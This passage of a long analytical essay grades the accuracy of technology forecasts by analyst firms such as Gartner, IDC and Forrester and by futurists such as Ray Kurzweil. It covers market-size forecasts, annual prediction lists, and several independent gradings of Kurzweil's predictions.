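IDC made the same kind of mistake with Microsoft's Windows Phone. Tech Monitor reports that in 2011 IDC predicted Windows Phone would overtake Apple's iOS by 2016, and that Windows Phone had less than 1% of the market by the fourth quarter of 2016. Tech Monitor's account seems to merge two forecasts. In March 2011, weeks after Nokia announced that it would drop Symbian for Windows Phone, IDC forecast that Windows Phone would have 20.9% of the market in 2015 and iOS 15.3%. In June 2012 IDC delayed the predicted overtaking to 2016 and narrowed the lead to 19.2% against 19.0%.

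Both forecasts were wrong, but the revision was in the right direction. IDC appears to have assumed that Nokia's customers would follow the company to its new software. That was defensible, since Nokia was still the world's largest phone maker, but it made the forecast depend on a single event. Clients would have learned more from a range of shares, or from a probability that Nokia would keep its customers, than from the single figure of 20.9%.

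### Driverless transport by 2030

RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological disruption, predicted in May 2017 that by 2030, and within ten years of regulators approving autonomous vehicles, 95% of the miles Americans travel by road would be in driverless electric cars owned by fleets. It expected people to stop buying cars because rides would be much cheaper than owning one.

The forecast could still come true, but only with extraordinary growth. Early in 2026 Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, was providing more than 400,000 rides a week, and it aimed to reach a million by the end of the year. If it succeeds and the average ride is five miles, its passengers will be traveling 260 million miles a year. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so that would be less than one mile in 10,000. To reach 95% of those miles by the end of 2030, the number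 of driverless miles would then have to double about every three and a half months for four years. Waymo's rides more than tripled in 2025, which means they doubled about every seven months.

RethinkX's headline named 2030, and a car maker or city planner reading it in 2017 would have planned for that year. The forecast was conditional, however, and counted ten years from the regulatory approval of driverless cars. The United States has no single national approval, and states make many of the rules, so RethinkX's supporters could argue that the ten years started late or have not started.

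### AI spending

Forecasters underestimated spending on AI. Alongside its 2022 estimate, IDC forecast that spending on AI-centric systems would grow 26.5% a year to more than $300 billion in 2026. In late 2023 it expected AI spending to pass $500 billion in 2027 (FutureCIO, *AI spending to grow to more than USD 500 billion in 2027*). In August 2024 it forecast $632 billion for 2028 (IDC, 2024).

In January Gartner (2026) forecast worldwide AI spending of $2.52 trillion for 2026. It raised this to $2.59 trillion in May and $2.7 trillion in September, according to Gartner (2026) and IANS's *Global AI spending to surge by 49.5 pc this year* (2026). Dividing the September figure by IDC's $300 billion would suggest that IDC was wrong by a factor of nine.

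Much of that factor comes from Gartner's definition, which counts rented computing power, servers, networks, chips and devices as well as software and services. IDC's later figures give a fairer comparison. IDC now puts spending on AI infrastructure alone at $487 billion in 2026, according to *AI Spending in 2026* (2026), a comparison of published figures by the digital agency Digital Applied. That hardware spending is about 60% higher than IDC's 2022 forecast for hardware, software and services together, and close to the 2023 forecast for all AI spending in 2027.

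IDC was therefore too low by at least a third, and probably by much more once software and services are included. Its 2022 forecast came out two months before ChatGPT, which partly excuses the error, but the 2023 and 2024 forecasts don't have that excuse because the boom had already begun. Newsbytes.PH reported that IDC attributed a later increase in its infrastructure forecast mainly to stronger-than-expected American demand for AI chips.

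Gartner's and IDC's forecasts are much closer when they count similar things. In November Gartner forecast $527.6 billion of spending on AI servers in 2026, only 8% above IDC's figure for infrastructure. But Gartner's total for infrastructure, including networks, devices and rented computing, works out at about $1.57 trillion, more than three times IDC's. Readers can't tell from the words "AI infrastructure" alone which of these amounts a headline refers to.

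Gartner expects AI spending to reach $4 trillion in 2027, a rise of 47.5%. Readers can check that forecast in about a year if Gartner still counts the same things as AI spending.

### Forecasts for the coming year

Research firms' short-range forecasts should be more accurate than their long-range ones, because errors have less time to compound. There seems to be no large independent study of their accuracy. The cases below are a few forecasts whose outcomes are known. They are not a fair sample, and several became well known because they were wrong.

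| What was forecast | Horizon | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone sales in 2005, early forecast | Under a year | 720 million | 817 million | 12% too low |
| Mobile phone sales in 2005, July forecast | Under six months | 779 million | 817 million | 5% too low |
| PC shipments in 2009 | Ten months | 257 million | 306 million | 16% too low |
| Subscribers to 27 new American cellular systems | Six months | – | 14% above forecast | 12% too low |
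| Mobile phone shipments in 2012 | About five years | 1.53 billion | 1.75 billion | 12% too low |

Gartner made the two phone forecasts for 2005 and the PC forecast. The figures for cellular systems come from a 1986 survey that Davis reports. The forecast in the last row starts from Gartner's count for 2007 and applies the growth rate IBM quoted for 2007 to 2012, 5.8% a year. By then the phone market was large and fairly mature, and this five-year forecast was as accurate as some forecasts made during the year they covered.

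These errors are small compared with those in the long-range forecasts, which were off by factors of two, three and a hundred. But most markets don't change much in a year, so these forecasts should be compared with an assumption of no change. The analysts did better than that in 2005. Phone sales the year before had been about 670 million, 18% below the 2005 total, and even Gartner's early forecast was closer.

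Gartner expected the financial crisis to cut PC shipments by 11.9% in 2009, which it called the "sharpest unit decline in history". Shipments rose by about 5% instead, so an assumption of no change would have been about 5% too low, while Gartner's forecast was 16% too low. Tech Monitor exaggerates the reversal by quoting Gartner's later report of the strongest growth in seven years, which described only the fourth quarter.

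Gartner's forecasts of worldwide IT spending in 2026 show how a small error in a total can hide a larger one in its growth. In February, Gartner expected spending to grow by 10.8%. It raised this to 13.5% in April (Gartner, 2026) and to 14.2% in July (Gartner, 2026). Between February and July, the forecast total rose by only 3.6%, from $6.15 trillion to $6.37 trillion, but the expected increase over 2025 rose by almost a third, from about $600 billion to about $790 billion. A supplier deciding how much new factory capacity to build would have cared far more about the change in the expected increase than the change in the total.

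## Annual lists of dated predictions

Every autumn Gartner publishes about ten "strategic predictions" for the coming years, and Forrester, IDC and Deloitte publish annual lists of their own. Gartner usually predicts that a certain percentage of organisations will do a certain thing by a certain year. Many dated predictions are never verified because nobody counts the things they describe, whereas somebody usually tries to count the sales in market-size forecasts.

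### What the standard sentence leaves out

In September 2026 Gartner predicted that by 2029, 60% of organisations deploying AI will have set up a dedicated function for "mapping AI total cost to value or profit". The 60% is a share of organisations, not a measure of confidence, and Gartner gives no probability that the share will get that high. If 60% is the analysts' middle estimate, the chance that the share will be 60% or more is about one in two.

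A grader also has to decide how much error to allow. A share of 45%, for example, would be a miss if Gartner meant "at least 60%", but a hit if the grader allows an error of 30% either way, as Bryce did with dates.

Around 2000, Gartner ended many of the "strategic planning assumptions" in its notes for clients with a figure for its confidence, such as "0.8 probability", but the public lists give no such figures.

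The prediction also omits today's share, so a client can't tell whether 60% is bold. Gartner could often supply that figure, because it surveys companies constantly. For example, it found that 22% of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first approach". The deadline is vague too, since "by 2029" could mean the start or end of that year. A "dedicated function" could be a department of twenty people or one accountant who checks AI spending once a week.

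With resolution criteria, the same prediction might read as follows (the 55% is invented):

> There is a 55% chance that, at the end of 2029, at least 60% of companies that use AI and have more than 1,000 employees will have a team with at least one full-time member whose written duties include comparing the full cost of AI with the income or savings from it. In January 2030, an outside polling firm will ask 500 such companies, drawn at random from a published list, and the percentage that report having such a team will settle the prediction. If nobody has published the results by the end of June 2030, the prediction is void.

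A survey of 500 companies has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so it could still give the wrong answer if the true share is close to 60%. But everyone would know the result, and a grader could calculate the forecaster's Brier score.

Repeating a survey is an easy way to check a prediction about adoption. In late 2023, 451 Research, a part of S&P Global, surveyed about a thousand people at organisations investing in AI on whether their organisations used generative AI and whether they expected to within a year. According to S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025), 41% of the organisations already used it, and 47% expected to be using it by the end of 2024. When the researchers asked again a year later, 60% were using it. The respondents' forecast was 13 points too low, while assuming no change would have been 19 points too low.

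Some dated predictions can't fail. Gartner (2017) predicted that by 2022 smart machines and robots "may replace" highly trained professionals in some tasks in medicine, law and IT, which would be true even if none had been replaced. Gartner (2016) similarly described its whole list of strategic predictions as "a provocative look at what might happen". But every entry on the 2014 and 2026 lists uses "will", and the press reports them that way. In *Gartner*, Kobie (2026) told readers of IT Pro that they had three years to prepare.

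### Ten predictions from 2014

Grading a whole list of predictions is fairer than picking out the most embarrassing ones. Gartner (2014) made ten predictions for "2015 and beyond", with deadlines between 2016 and 2020. Only one concerns a quantity that other organisations regularly measure. Gartner predicted that mobile devices would account for half of US digital commerce revenue by 2017. The research firm eMarketer put mobile's share of US online retail sales that year at about 35%, so the prediction was too high by about 15 percentage points.

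One prediction was that nearly 20% of online sellers of durable goods would be using 3D printing to personalise their products by 2017. A survey could have tested this, but there doesn't seem to have been one. Another was that a "significant disruptive digital business" conceived by a computer algorithm would launch by 2017. Whether any business qualifies is a matter of judgement, though no well-known company fits the description.

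Six more are practically impossible to grade. Some depend on terms that only Gartner could apply, such as the "deliberately unstable processes" that it predicted 70% of successful digital business models would rely on. Others make causal claims. Gartner predicted that wireless health monitoring would add half a year to life expectancy in the developed world by 2020. Life expectancy fell in many rich countries that year because of covid-19, but the prediction could still be true if it would have fallen half a year further without the monitors.

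The remaining entry received the most attention. Gartner predicted that by the end of 2016 "more than $2 billion in online shopping" would be "performed exclusively by mobile digital assistants" such as Siri. Unusually, Gartner showed how it calculated the figure. It expected about 2.5% of mobile users, or 40 million out of 1.6 billion, to trust an assistant with $50 a year. A sceptical client could have questioned each of these numbers. Gartner (2015) repeated the prediction three months later.

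Nobody counted such purchases in 2016. In early 2018 the consultancy OC&C estimated voice shopping in the United States and Britain at about $2 billion a year, but this included orders through home speakers such as the Amazon Echo, which are not mobile. The word "exclusively" in the prediction also rules out any purchase where the shopper took over to choose or pay. The prediction was almost certainly wrong, though a strict grader would mark it unverified.

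The 2014 list had one good feature. Gartner gave each prediction a "near-term flag", an earlier sign that clients could watch for. Such a flag is useful only if it is unlikely to appear when the prediction is going wrong. For the shopping prediction, the flag was that assistants would be filling in names, addresses and card details by the end of 2015. But phone browsers could already fill in forms in 2014, so software might pass that test without doing any shopping. Another flag was "an increase" in retailers' location-based offers, for which Gartner set no minimum.

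### One job in three

Three other Gartner predictions are worth grading because they became widely known. They aren't a fair sample, because journalists prefer startling predictions, which are probably less likely to come true than dull ones.

At the conference where Gartner presented the 2014 list, its head of research, Peter Sondergaard, predicted that by 2025 "one in three jobs will be converted to software, robots and smart machines" (Barajas, 2014, *Smart robots will take over a third of jobs by 2025*). According to Computerworld, he reasoned that machines had graded multiple-choice tests for years, were starting to grade essays, and would move on to financial analysis and medical diagnosis.

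Sondergaard was largely right about what machines would be able to do, but wrong about jobs. The United States had about 140 million payroll jobs in late 2014 and almost 160 million in late 2025. If a third of the 2014 jobs, about 47 million, had been automated, employers would have had to create well over 60 million others in eleven years to reach the 2025 total. There is no sign of automation on that scale. Gartner didn't say which countries it meant, but the prediction was wrong on any ordinary reading.

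The claim had changed within four months. In February 2015, Silicon Republic's *The Interview* reported that Sondergaard expected a third of existing "knowledge worker jobs" to disappear by 2025. If knowledge workers hold four jobs in ten, that is about 13% of all jobs instead of 33%. Gartner later predicted that AI would create more jobs than it removed after 2020. Horses for Sources, a blog owned by a competing analyst firm, mocked this as a complete reversal in *Gartner fails spectacularly with its 180 degree flip*. Forecasters ought to change their minds when the evidence changes, but if they don't withdraw the old prediction, they can later point to whichever version did better.

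### A quarter fewer searches

Gartner (2024) predicted in February that "traditional search engine volume" would fall by a quarter by 2026 as people turned to AI chatbots, which would also take market share from search marketing. The announcement didn't give a baseline year, a data source or a definition of "traditional". Search Engine Land pointed out at the time that only subscribers could read the underlying research. The deadline either passed in January or is less than a month away, depending on whether "by 2026" means the start or the end of the year.

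Google handles roughly nine in ten searches worldwide. In October its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that queries were growing at the fastest rate in five years (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Alphabet says AI investments push Search query growth to fastest pace*). If Google's volume has not fallen since 2024, total search volume can't have dropped by more than about 10%, even if everyone had stopped using other search engines.

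Pichai had an obvious reason to announce good news, but the accounts of Google's parent company, Alphabet, are consistent with what he said. In the third quarter people clicked on 8% more Google ads than a year earlier, and each click cost advertisers 4% more, according to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026). Together these increases explain the 12% rise in search revenue reported in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Ad clicks are not searches, but it would be odd for them to rise if people were searching a quarter less.

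A marketer reading Gartner's announcement in 2024 would have expected people to use Google much less, but they use it more. Gartner's best defence is that it predicted a fall only in "traditional" searches. Google now offers AI Mode, where people put questions to a chatbot. These queries are about three times as long as traditional searches, according to Kanchwala in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. If only searches that return a plain list of links count as traditional, their number may well have fallen by 25%. Outsiders can't check because Alphabet doesn't publish separate totals.

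Gartner's own research also counts against the prediction. Gartner (2026) surveyed 377 American consumers and found that only about a third thought chatbots were as good as search engines for learning something new. It concluded that generative AI tools were "far from replacing traditional channels".

The part about market share is harder to judge. Search marketing could be growing and still lose share if advertising in chatbots is growing faster. The advice to rely less on search engines may have been sound for some clients. Abu-Fadel notes that newsrooms are getting fewer visitors from Google even as queries rise.

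In January 2025 Gartner (2025) similarly predicted that the use of mobile apps would fall by 25% by 2027 as people turned to AI assistants. Graders will need to know whether "use" means downloads, visits or minutes. The same announcement predicted that by 2026 more than a third of web content would be created for AI-powered search. Checking this would require knowing why people created the content.

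### Abandoned AI projects

The most successful of Gartner's well-known predictions is also among the most pessimistic. In July 2024, Gartner (2024) predicted that "at least 30%" of generative AI projects would be abandoned after proof of concept (a small trial) by the end of 2025. Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* later put the figure at 50% or more, and Computer Weekly's *Why 50% of GenAI projects fail* confirms that this figure refers to the end of 2025.

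Gartner judged its own prediction. It says it analysed hundreds of projects but doesn't name a survey, and it gives the same four reasons for the failures, word for word, as it did in the prediction. S&P Global provides better evidence. Its survey respondents estimated that their organisations scrapped 46% of AI proofs of concept on average before production.

That survey only roughly matches Gartner's prediction. The researchers ran it a year before the deadline and asked about all AI projects, not only generative ones. They also averaged across organisations, whereas Gartner's prediction was about the share of projects. If one company scraps 20 of its 100 trials and another scraps both of its two, the average company has scrapped 60% of its trials, but the two together have scrapped only 22%. Even so, 46% is far enough above 30% that the prediction was probably right.

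It was also an easy prediction. In 2020 Gartner had reported that only 53% of AI projects made it from prototype to production, so the base rate for failure was already close to half. "At least 30%" would be correct even if the rate fell well below that. A client who budgeted for 30% of projects to be dropped would have set aside far too little if half were. Dropping a trial also isn't always a failure, because companies run trials to find out cheaply whether to continue.

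### Forrester, IDC and Deloitte

Other firms' lists have produced some clearer results. This section covers a handful of cases with good outcome data, so it can't show which firm is most accurate.

Forrester predicted that advertising spending would go flat in 2018 and cause "a painful correction" for agencies and advertising technology companies. Tech Monitor reports that spending rose 6.3% in Britain, the ninth year of growth in a row, and 4.1% in the United States. The prediction was bold because it went against the trend, and a forecaster who assumed continued growth would have been right. To Forrester's credit, the prediction was also easy to grade.

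In January 2013, Deloitte correctly predicted that manufacturers would ship more than a billion smartphones that year for the first time. IDC later counted 1,004 million shipments. Gartner counted only 968 million smartphones, but it was measuring sales to users, and Deloitte had specified shipments. The prediction was only moderately difficult, because shipments had grown by more than 40% in 2012 and the same growth in 2013 would have been enough to pass a billion.

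IDC was more cautious in March 2013 and forecast about 919 million, 9% below its own later count. Its headline prediction, that smartphones would outsell simpler phones for the first time that year, still came true easily, because it only required smartphones to pass half the market and they reached 55%.

### How an "if" protects a forecast

A condition can make a prediction much harder to refute. In an October 2026 headline, Gartner predicted that 30% of workers replaced by AI will be rehired by 2029 "if Organisations Don't Overhaul Workforce Planning". Gartner does not define an overhaul, so the prediction can be shown to be wrong only if employers clearly carry on as before and few of the workers are rehired.

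The condition appears only in the headline of the Gartner announcement. In the text, Gartner predicts without conditions that 30% "will be rehired", which is an ordinary forecast that can fail. Gartner then recommends its new framework for workforce planning, so the condition also advertises a product.

Conditional forecasts can be fair, and Gartner could easily have fixed this one. It had surveyed 297 heads of human resources in July and found that only 19% of organisations had effective workforce planning. It could have predicted 30% rehiring if that share was still below, say, 40% in 2029, and promised to repeat the survey so that anyone could check whether the condition had been met.

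Rehiring also needs a definition. In September, Gartner wrote that the workers "will need to be rehired", according to *A third of employees laid off due to AI* (Gibson, 2026). That prediction could be true even if nobody rehired them. The October wording is better, but it leaves unclear whether the same person has to return to the same employer, and who decides that AI replaced them.

### What can be graded by 2030

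The September 2026 list contains ten predictions. In the table, "by 2029" means by the end of that year, which is the reading more favorable to Gartner. The Global 500 is a list of the world's largest companies by revenue.

| Prediction | Deadline | Could outsiders grade it? |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the Global 500 control AI costs in real time | 2028 | Yes, by asking 500 named companies |
| 60% of organisations deploying AI have a dedicated function for its costs and value | 2029 | Yes, by survey |
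| 80% of new applications are meant to last less than a year | 2029 | No, because nobody records all new applications or their intended lifespan |
| 25% of the Global 500 "continuously innovate" AI-powered offerings made of components | 2029 | No, because almost any large company could qualify |
| 80% of the Global 500 make a technology chief the "Evidence Custodian" for AI by contract | 2030 | Yes, if companies disclose the contracts |
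| Physical AI assists 80% of front-line workers at international companies | 2030 | Yes, with a definition of "assists" |
| 80% of organisations with public-facing AI have suffered a cost exhaustion attack | 2030 | Partly, because victims may mistake an attack for heavy use |
| Large companies own $10 trillion in energy | 2030 | Not until Gartner explains what the figure measures |
| More than 10 billion AI agents clog public services | 2030 | No, because there is no count of agents and no test for "clog" |
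| Insurers, not regulators, drive AI governance | 2030 | Only as a matter of opinion |

About half of the predictions could be judged right or wrong, the first of them in early 2029. The energy prediction might already be true, because it concerns the Global 2000, and the best-known list of that name includes oil companies and electricity suppliers, which own energy assets worth trillions of dollars. Gartner presumably meant companies in other industries, but it doesn't say so in its summary.

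Seven of the ten predictions include a percentage, and in four of them it is 80%. Those four are about different subjects (robots, software, cyberattacks and executives' contracts), and separate calculations are unlikely to have all produced the same number, so 80% probably means "most".

Gibson reports another Gartner prediction from September with an earlier deadline. Gartner predicted that by 2027, 75% of organisations that treat AI's productivity gains mainly as cost savings will be "eclipsed by competitors" that reinvest those gains. Grading this prediction will require a measure of being eclipsed.

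### Firms that grade themselves

In 2014, DevX's *Hey Gartner, Where's Your Dog Food?* asked why companies that sold advice on data analysis did not analyse their own predictions. The article speculated that the predictions were random guesses, but offered no evidence.

A year later Ian Campbell, the head of Nucleus Research, a smaller analyst firm, wrote that the firm had made 120 predictions in twelve years and that 94.2% had come true, which works out to 113 right and 7 wrong. He challenged Gartner and other firms to publish their own scores. *Tech Predictions Accuracy Challenge* (Campbell, 2015) does not include a list of the predictions, the grading rules or the name of a judge.

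Nucleus chose what to predict and apparently also judged which predictions had come true. If its predictions had had an average 80% chance of coming true, it could have expected about 96 hits and would almost never have reached 113 by luck. Without the list of predictions, nobody can tell whether the analysts had unusual insight, the predictions were close to certain when they made them, or the grading was generous.

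Campbell attributes the result to frequent contact with the people who use the software, which is a plausible advantage. But he also criticises rivals who "swing for the rafters", and a firm that avoids bold predictions will have a higher hit rate whether or not it knows more. The State of AI Report claims only 53%, but that score is better evidence because the report lists every prediction with its grade, so readers can dispute the grades.

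Renee Murphy, a Forrester analyst, told Tech Monitor that the company reviews its predictions every year. She also said that analysts are "pretty much left alone" when making a prediction, which makes the review afterwards more important. But the published version covers only some of the predictions, and Forrester chooses which.

Many of Gartner's "Predicts" reports for subscribers review one earlier prediction that was largely right and one that missed. This is candid, but choosing one of each guarantees a 50% hit rate regardless of how accurate the analysts were.

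To produce a useful score, a firm would have to publish all its predictions with resolution criteria and let an outsider grade them. It would also need a measure of how difficult each prediction was. The simplest is to ask several well-informed outsiders, on the day of publication, how likely they think each prediction is. If they give a prediction a 95% chance, the firm deserves little credit when it comes true. Greg Morley, the head of IT at the British company United Living, told Tech Monitor that he had bought no analyst reports in five years but would be keen to subscribe to an independent review of what the big firms had got right and wrong.

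## The records of futurists and foresight firms

A few individual futurists have had the kind of independent review that Morley wanted for analyst firms, and Ray Kurzweil has had the most. By his own count, 86% of his predictions for 2009 were correct or nearly so, while his harshest grader put his hit rate at 7%. The gap matters commercially because people buy more than books on the strength of Kurzweil's reputation. He and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University, which charged $15,000 for a nine-day executive course on exponentially advancing technologies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*.

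### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil, an inventor, began collecting data on technology around 1980 because he thought most inventions failed through bad timing. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) says the data followed very regular curves, and that information technology's capacity and its performance for the price grow exponentially. He calls this the law of accelerating returns and applies it to computing, communications and genetics, but not to products such as razors.

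Any single technology follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. Kurzweil argues that engineers then develop a replacement, whose own S-curve continues the overall trend. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes in this way, and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. He also thinks the growth rate increases, because engineers use each generation of technology to build the next.

Forecasts of this kind are very sensitive to the assumed doubling time. A quantity that doubles every d years grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t years. Over 20 years, it grows by a factor of about 1,000,000 if it doubles every year, 10,000 if it doubles every 18 months, and 1,000 if it doubles every two years. Even a forecaster who correctly predicts how powerful computers will be still has to guess what people will do with them.

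Luu, a software engineer, objects that Kurzweil studies the shape of a curve and ignores what produces it. By 2000, undergraduate courses taught that shrinking transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed, yet Kurzweil was predicting that progress would accelerate.

Luu's clearest example is Kurzweil's forecast about life expectancy. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to the human lifespan every year, and would be adding more than a year every year within a decade. People's remaining life expectancy would then stop shrinking as they aged. But life expectancy was rising by only about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date from 2011 to 2029.

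### From 86% to 7%

Kurzweil's 86% figure is based on 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He judged 115 of them entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", by which he meant likely to come true within a year or two. He called 17 partially correct and three wrong. IEEE Spectrum reported another count, in which he divided the same book's predictions for 2009 into 108 and judged 102 (94%) entirely or essentially correct.

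Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, wanted a more reliable figure. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split the same material into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". Of their 531 ratings, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, rated the same statements under almost the same instructions. In that group, 30% of ratings were on the true side and 57% on the false side.

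Armstrong told volunteers to be strict about the wording of Kurzweil's predictions but lenient about dates and difficulty. They were to give no credit for ambiguity and to count a prediction only if someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it. But they were to allow a two-year grace period, until the end of 2011, and not to mark a prediction down for being obvious.

Armstrong later repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers. According to the technology news site Slashdot, the volunteers rated 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false. They unanimously rated five statements false, all about virtual reality. One was Kurzweil's prediction that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through people's glasses.

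Luu graded a different list, Wikipedia's summary of Kurzweil's predictions, because Diamandis had cited it in support of the 86% figure. Luu found four of the 59 predictions correct. More than half of the predictions were for 2019, and fewer than 20 were for 2009.

| Grader | What they graded | Correct or partly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86%, plus 12% "partially correct" |
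| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | 42% |
| Second group of volunteers | 171 of the same statements | 30% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 statements about 2019 | 24% |
| Luu | 59 predictions, most of them for 2019 | 7% |

Luu thinks even the volunteers' figures are too generous, because they add up individual ratings. If each statement gets the average of its ratings instead, only three of the 105 statements about 2019 count as "true". But averaging makes both extremes rarer, because a few dissenting volunteers can pull any statement towards the middle. The share rated "false" also falls, from 52% to 30%. Averaging therefore doesn't show that the actual hit rate was 3%, though false statements heavily outnumbered true ones under both methods.

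### Three predictions under three sets of rules

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 "cables are disappearing" and that mice, microphones, displays and printers would use short-range wireless connections. He graded the direction of change and marked this correct, since he had never said that the cables would all be gone. Armstrong, who graded ten predictions himself as a trial, called it weakly true. Luu marked it wrong because cables had not come close to disappearing even by 2022.

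Kurzweil also predicted that computers with high-resolution displays would range in size from rings, pins and credit cards up to thin books. He called this essentially correct and pointed to the iPod nano, a music player not much larger than a credit card. Luu marked it wrong because only the book-sized computers existed and the prediction required all four sizes. Armstrong's scale includes verdicts in between, such as "weakly false".

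The third case is about timing. Kurzweil expected a top supercomputer to perform 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009, and IBM's Sequoia reached that speed in 2012. Kurzweil regards an error of a few years as minor. The prediction fails by a few months under Armstrong's rules and by three years on a literal reading like Luu's. It narrowly succeeds under Bryce's rule, which allowed an error of 30% of the time between the forecast and its target date.

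One critic called this prediction "laughably wrong", which was unfair because being three years late is good for a ten-year forecast. But Kurzweil took up forecasting to get the timing of his inventions right, and for that purpose a few years matter a great deal. A company that built a product for the computers he expected in 2009 could have run out of money before they arrived in 2012.

The score also depends on how the grader splits the text into predictions. One passage said that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted two statements, and one of his volunteers marked the first false and the second true. A grader who treated the passage as one prediction would have marked it all false. Luu treated the claim that neural networks and genetic algorithms would be in wide use by 2019 as one prediction,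 and marked it wrong because only neural networks were. A student who read it in 1999 and specialised in neural networks would still have done very well.

None of these gradings has a control. A reader of Armstrong's results proposed applying the same rules to a self-described psychic's 1998 book of dated technology predictions. The psychic's score would show how many hits a confident writer can get without any method. Another control would be to give half the graders the opposite of each prediction, such as "cables are not disappearing". If most graders in each group accepted the version they saw, the wording would be too loose to test.

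### Kurzweil's dates for AI

Kurzweil has long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who question it in writing will be unable to tell it from a person. In 2002 he made a $20,000 bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. In 2010 he complained that his critics thought such predictions were off by decades or centuries.

At the end of 2026 Kurzweil's date looks good and may even prove cautious, and few people would now say he was wrong by centuries. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) found that people who chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to act human, picked the model as the human 73% of the time. The bet sets a harder test, with two-hour interviews, and is still open.

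Several smaller predictions about AI also came true late. Kurzweil expected that by 2019 people would talk to computerised assistants whose personalities they could choose, that some would form deep relationships with them, and that computers would make their own art and music. Luu rejected the claims about assistants and art, which was reasonable for 2019, but all three are ordinary in 2026. Carbon nanotube chips and fully convincing virtual touch, which Kurzweil also expected by 2019, are still not in general use. By about 2020, one commenter on Armstrong's results had noticed that Kurzweil did better on software than on hardware and biology.

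Kurzweil's record is hard to sum up in one percentage. In 1999, he was a better guide than most of his critics on whether to take human-level AI seriously within a working lifetime, but a company that used his dates for 2009 and 2019 to time product launches would usually have launched too early.

### Luu's review of other futurists

Luu assessed eight futurists, including Kurzweil. To avoid choosing convenient targets, Luu took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and dropped those who had made few or no predictions that anyone could check yet, such as Stephen Hawking. The highest score among the eight was 10%.

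Luu graded the introduction and first chapter of *Futurewise* (1998), by the British business speaker Patrick Dixon, and counted eight correct predictions out of 79. Dixon was right that mobile phones would replace landlines for most uses. He also correctly foresaw that phone lines would get much cheaper, but wrongly concluded that most households in rich countries would have several numbers by 2005.

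The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% for *Visions* (1997), although he had interviewed more than 150 scientists. He expected commodity prices to fall by 60% by 2020, but a standard index was higher that year than in 1997. He also expected microprocessors to cost a tenth of a cent. Luu read only about half the book and left out every prediction that something "may" happen. Full credit for one prediction that got half would have raised the score to 6%, which implies that Kaku earned half a mark out of about 17. With so few predictions, the difference between Kaku's and Dixon's scores means little.

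Gerard O'Neill, another physicist, noticed that earlier futurists had underestimated space travel, so he predicted a great deal of it, including many space colonies by about 2010. Only a few of his predictions had reached their dates when Luu reviewed them, and Luu found none of those correct.

John Naisbitt and Alvin Toffler sold far more books than most futurists, but Luu found most of their claims too vague to score. For *Megatrends* (1982), Naisbitt's firm analysed more than two million articles from local American newspapers. He reasoned that newspapers have a fixed amount of space, so a new subject can get more coverage only if readers lose interest in an old one. This showed him what Americans were talking about, but his conclusions were often vague, such as the claim that new information technologies would first be used for old industrial tasks and then gradually lead to new activities.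 Luu thought Naisbitt's general picture was better than most, particularly on the shift from an industrial to an information society.

Toffler argued in *Future Shock* (1970) that change was speeding up so much that it would make people ill. He supported this with trends such as the speed of travel, which had risen from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 18,000 in orbit. Luu remarks that Toffler often picked trends that were about to stop. Toffler gave few firm dates, but he did expect settlements under the ocean "long before" 2000.

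Pessimists don't seem to have done better, though Luu looked at them only briefly. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. He later changed the period to "the 1970s and 1980s", and eventually denied ever making predictions.

### Habits of better forecasters

Since none of the eight did well, Luu added some people known for good predictions. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his nine predictions from 2004 right. Bryan Caplan, an economist who bets on his opinions, had won all 23 of his settled bets. Internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s contained too few dates to be scored, but Luu was impressed by how early the company's leaders saw that the web browser could become more important than the operating system.

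Luu thinks these people had an advantage because they knew their subjects in detail and studied their own past mistakes. Yegge said Luu's grading of his predictions was too generous. The futurists more often applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth or quantum physics, to everything and advertised their hits without counting the misses. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had earlier found that political experts with one big idea made worse forecasts.

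This part of the review is much weaker than the grading because Luu chose the better forecasters from memory, and people remember forecasters who turned out to be right. Luu replies that Yegge remained accurate after Luu first noticed him, which helps in Yegge's case. But Microsoft's memos are famous partly because the company succeeded, and nobody collects the equally confident memos of companies that disappeared.

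The tasks were also different. Yegge mostly looked five to ten years ahead in his own industry, while Caplan waited for other people to make rash claims and then bet against them. A perfect record on such bets shows good judgement about which ones to take, but it would not have given anyone early notice of the smartphone. Luu acknowledges this, and also cites Steve Ballmer as a case where knowledge was not enough. Ballmer had Microsoft's resources behind him when he said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant market share.

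The scores depend on one grader, Luu, who read each sentence strictly. Luu's only firm example of a wrong prediction by Naisbitt, about the price of home computers in 2000, relies on a quick search for the price of electronics in 1982. But strictness alone can't explain the results, since Luu gave Dixon a hit for saying that digital cameras would rival film by 2020, although they had done so many years earlier. Another grader would probably have raised most of the scores, but it is hard to see how any grader could have scored Kaku or Dixon close to 50%.

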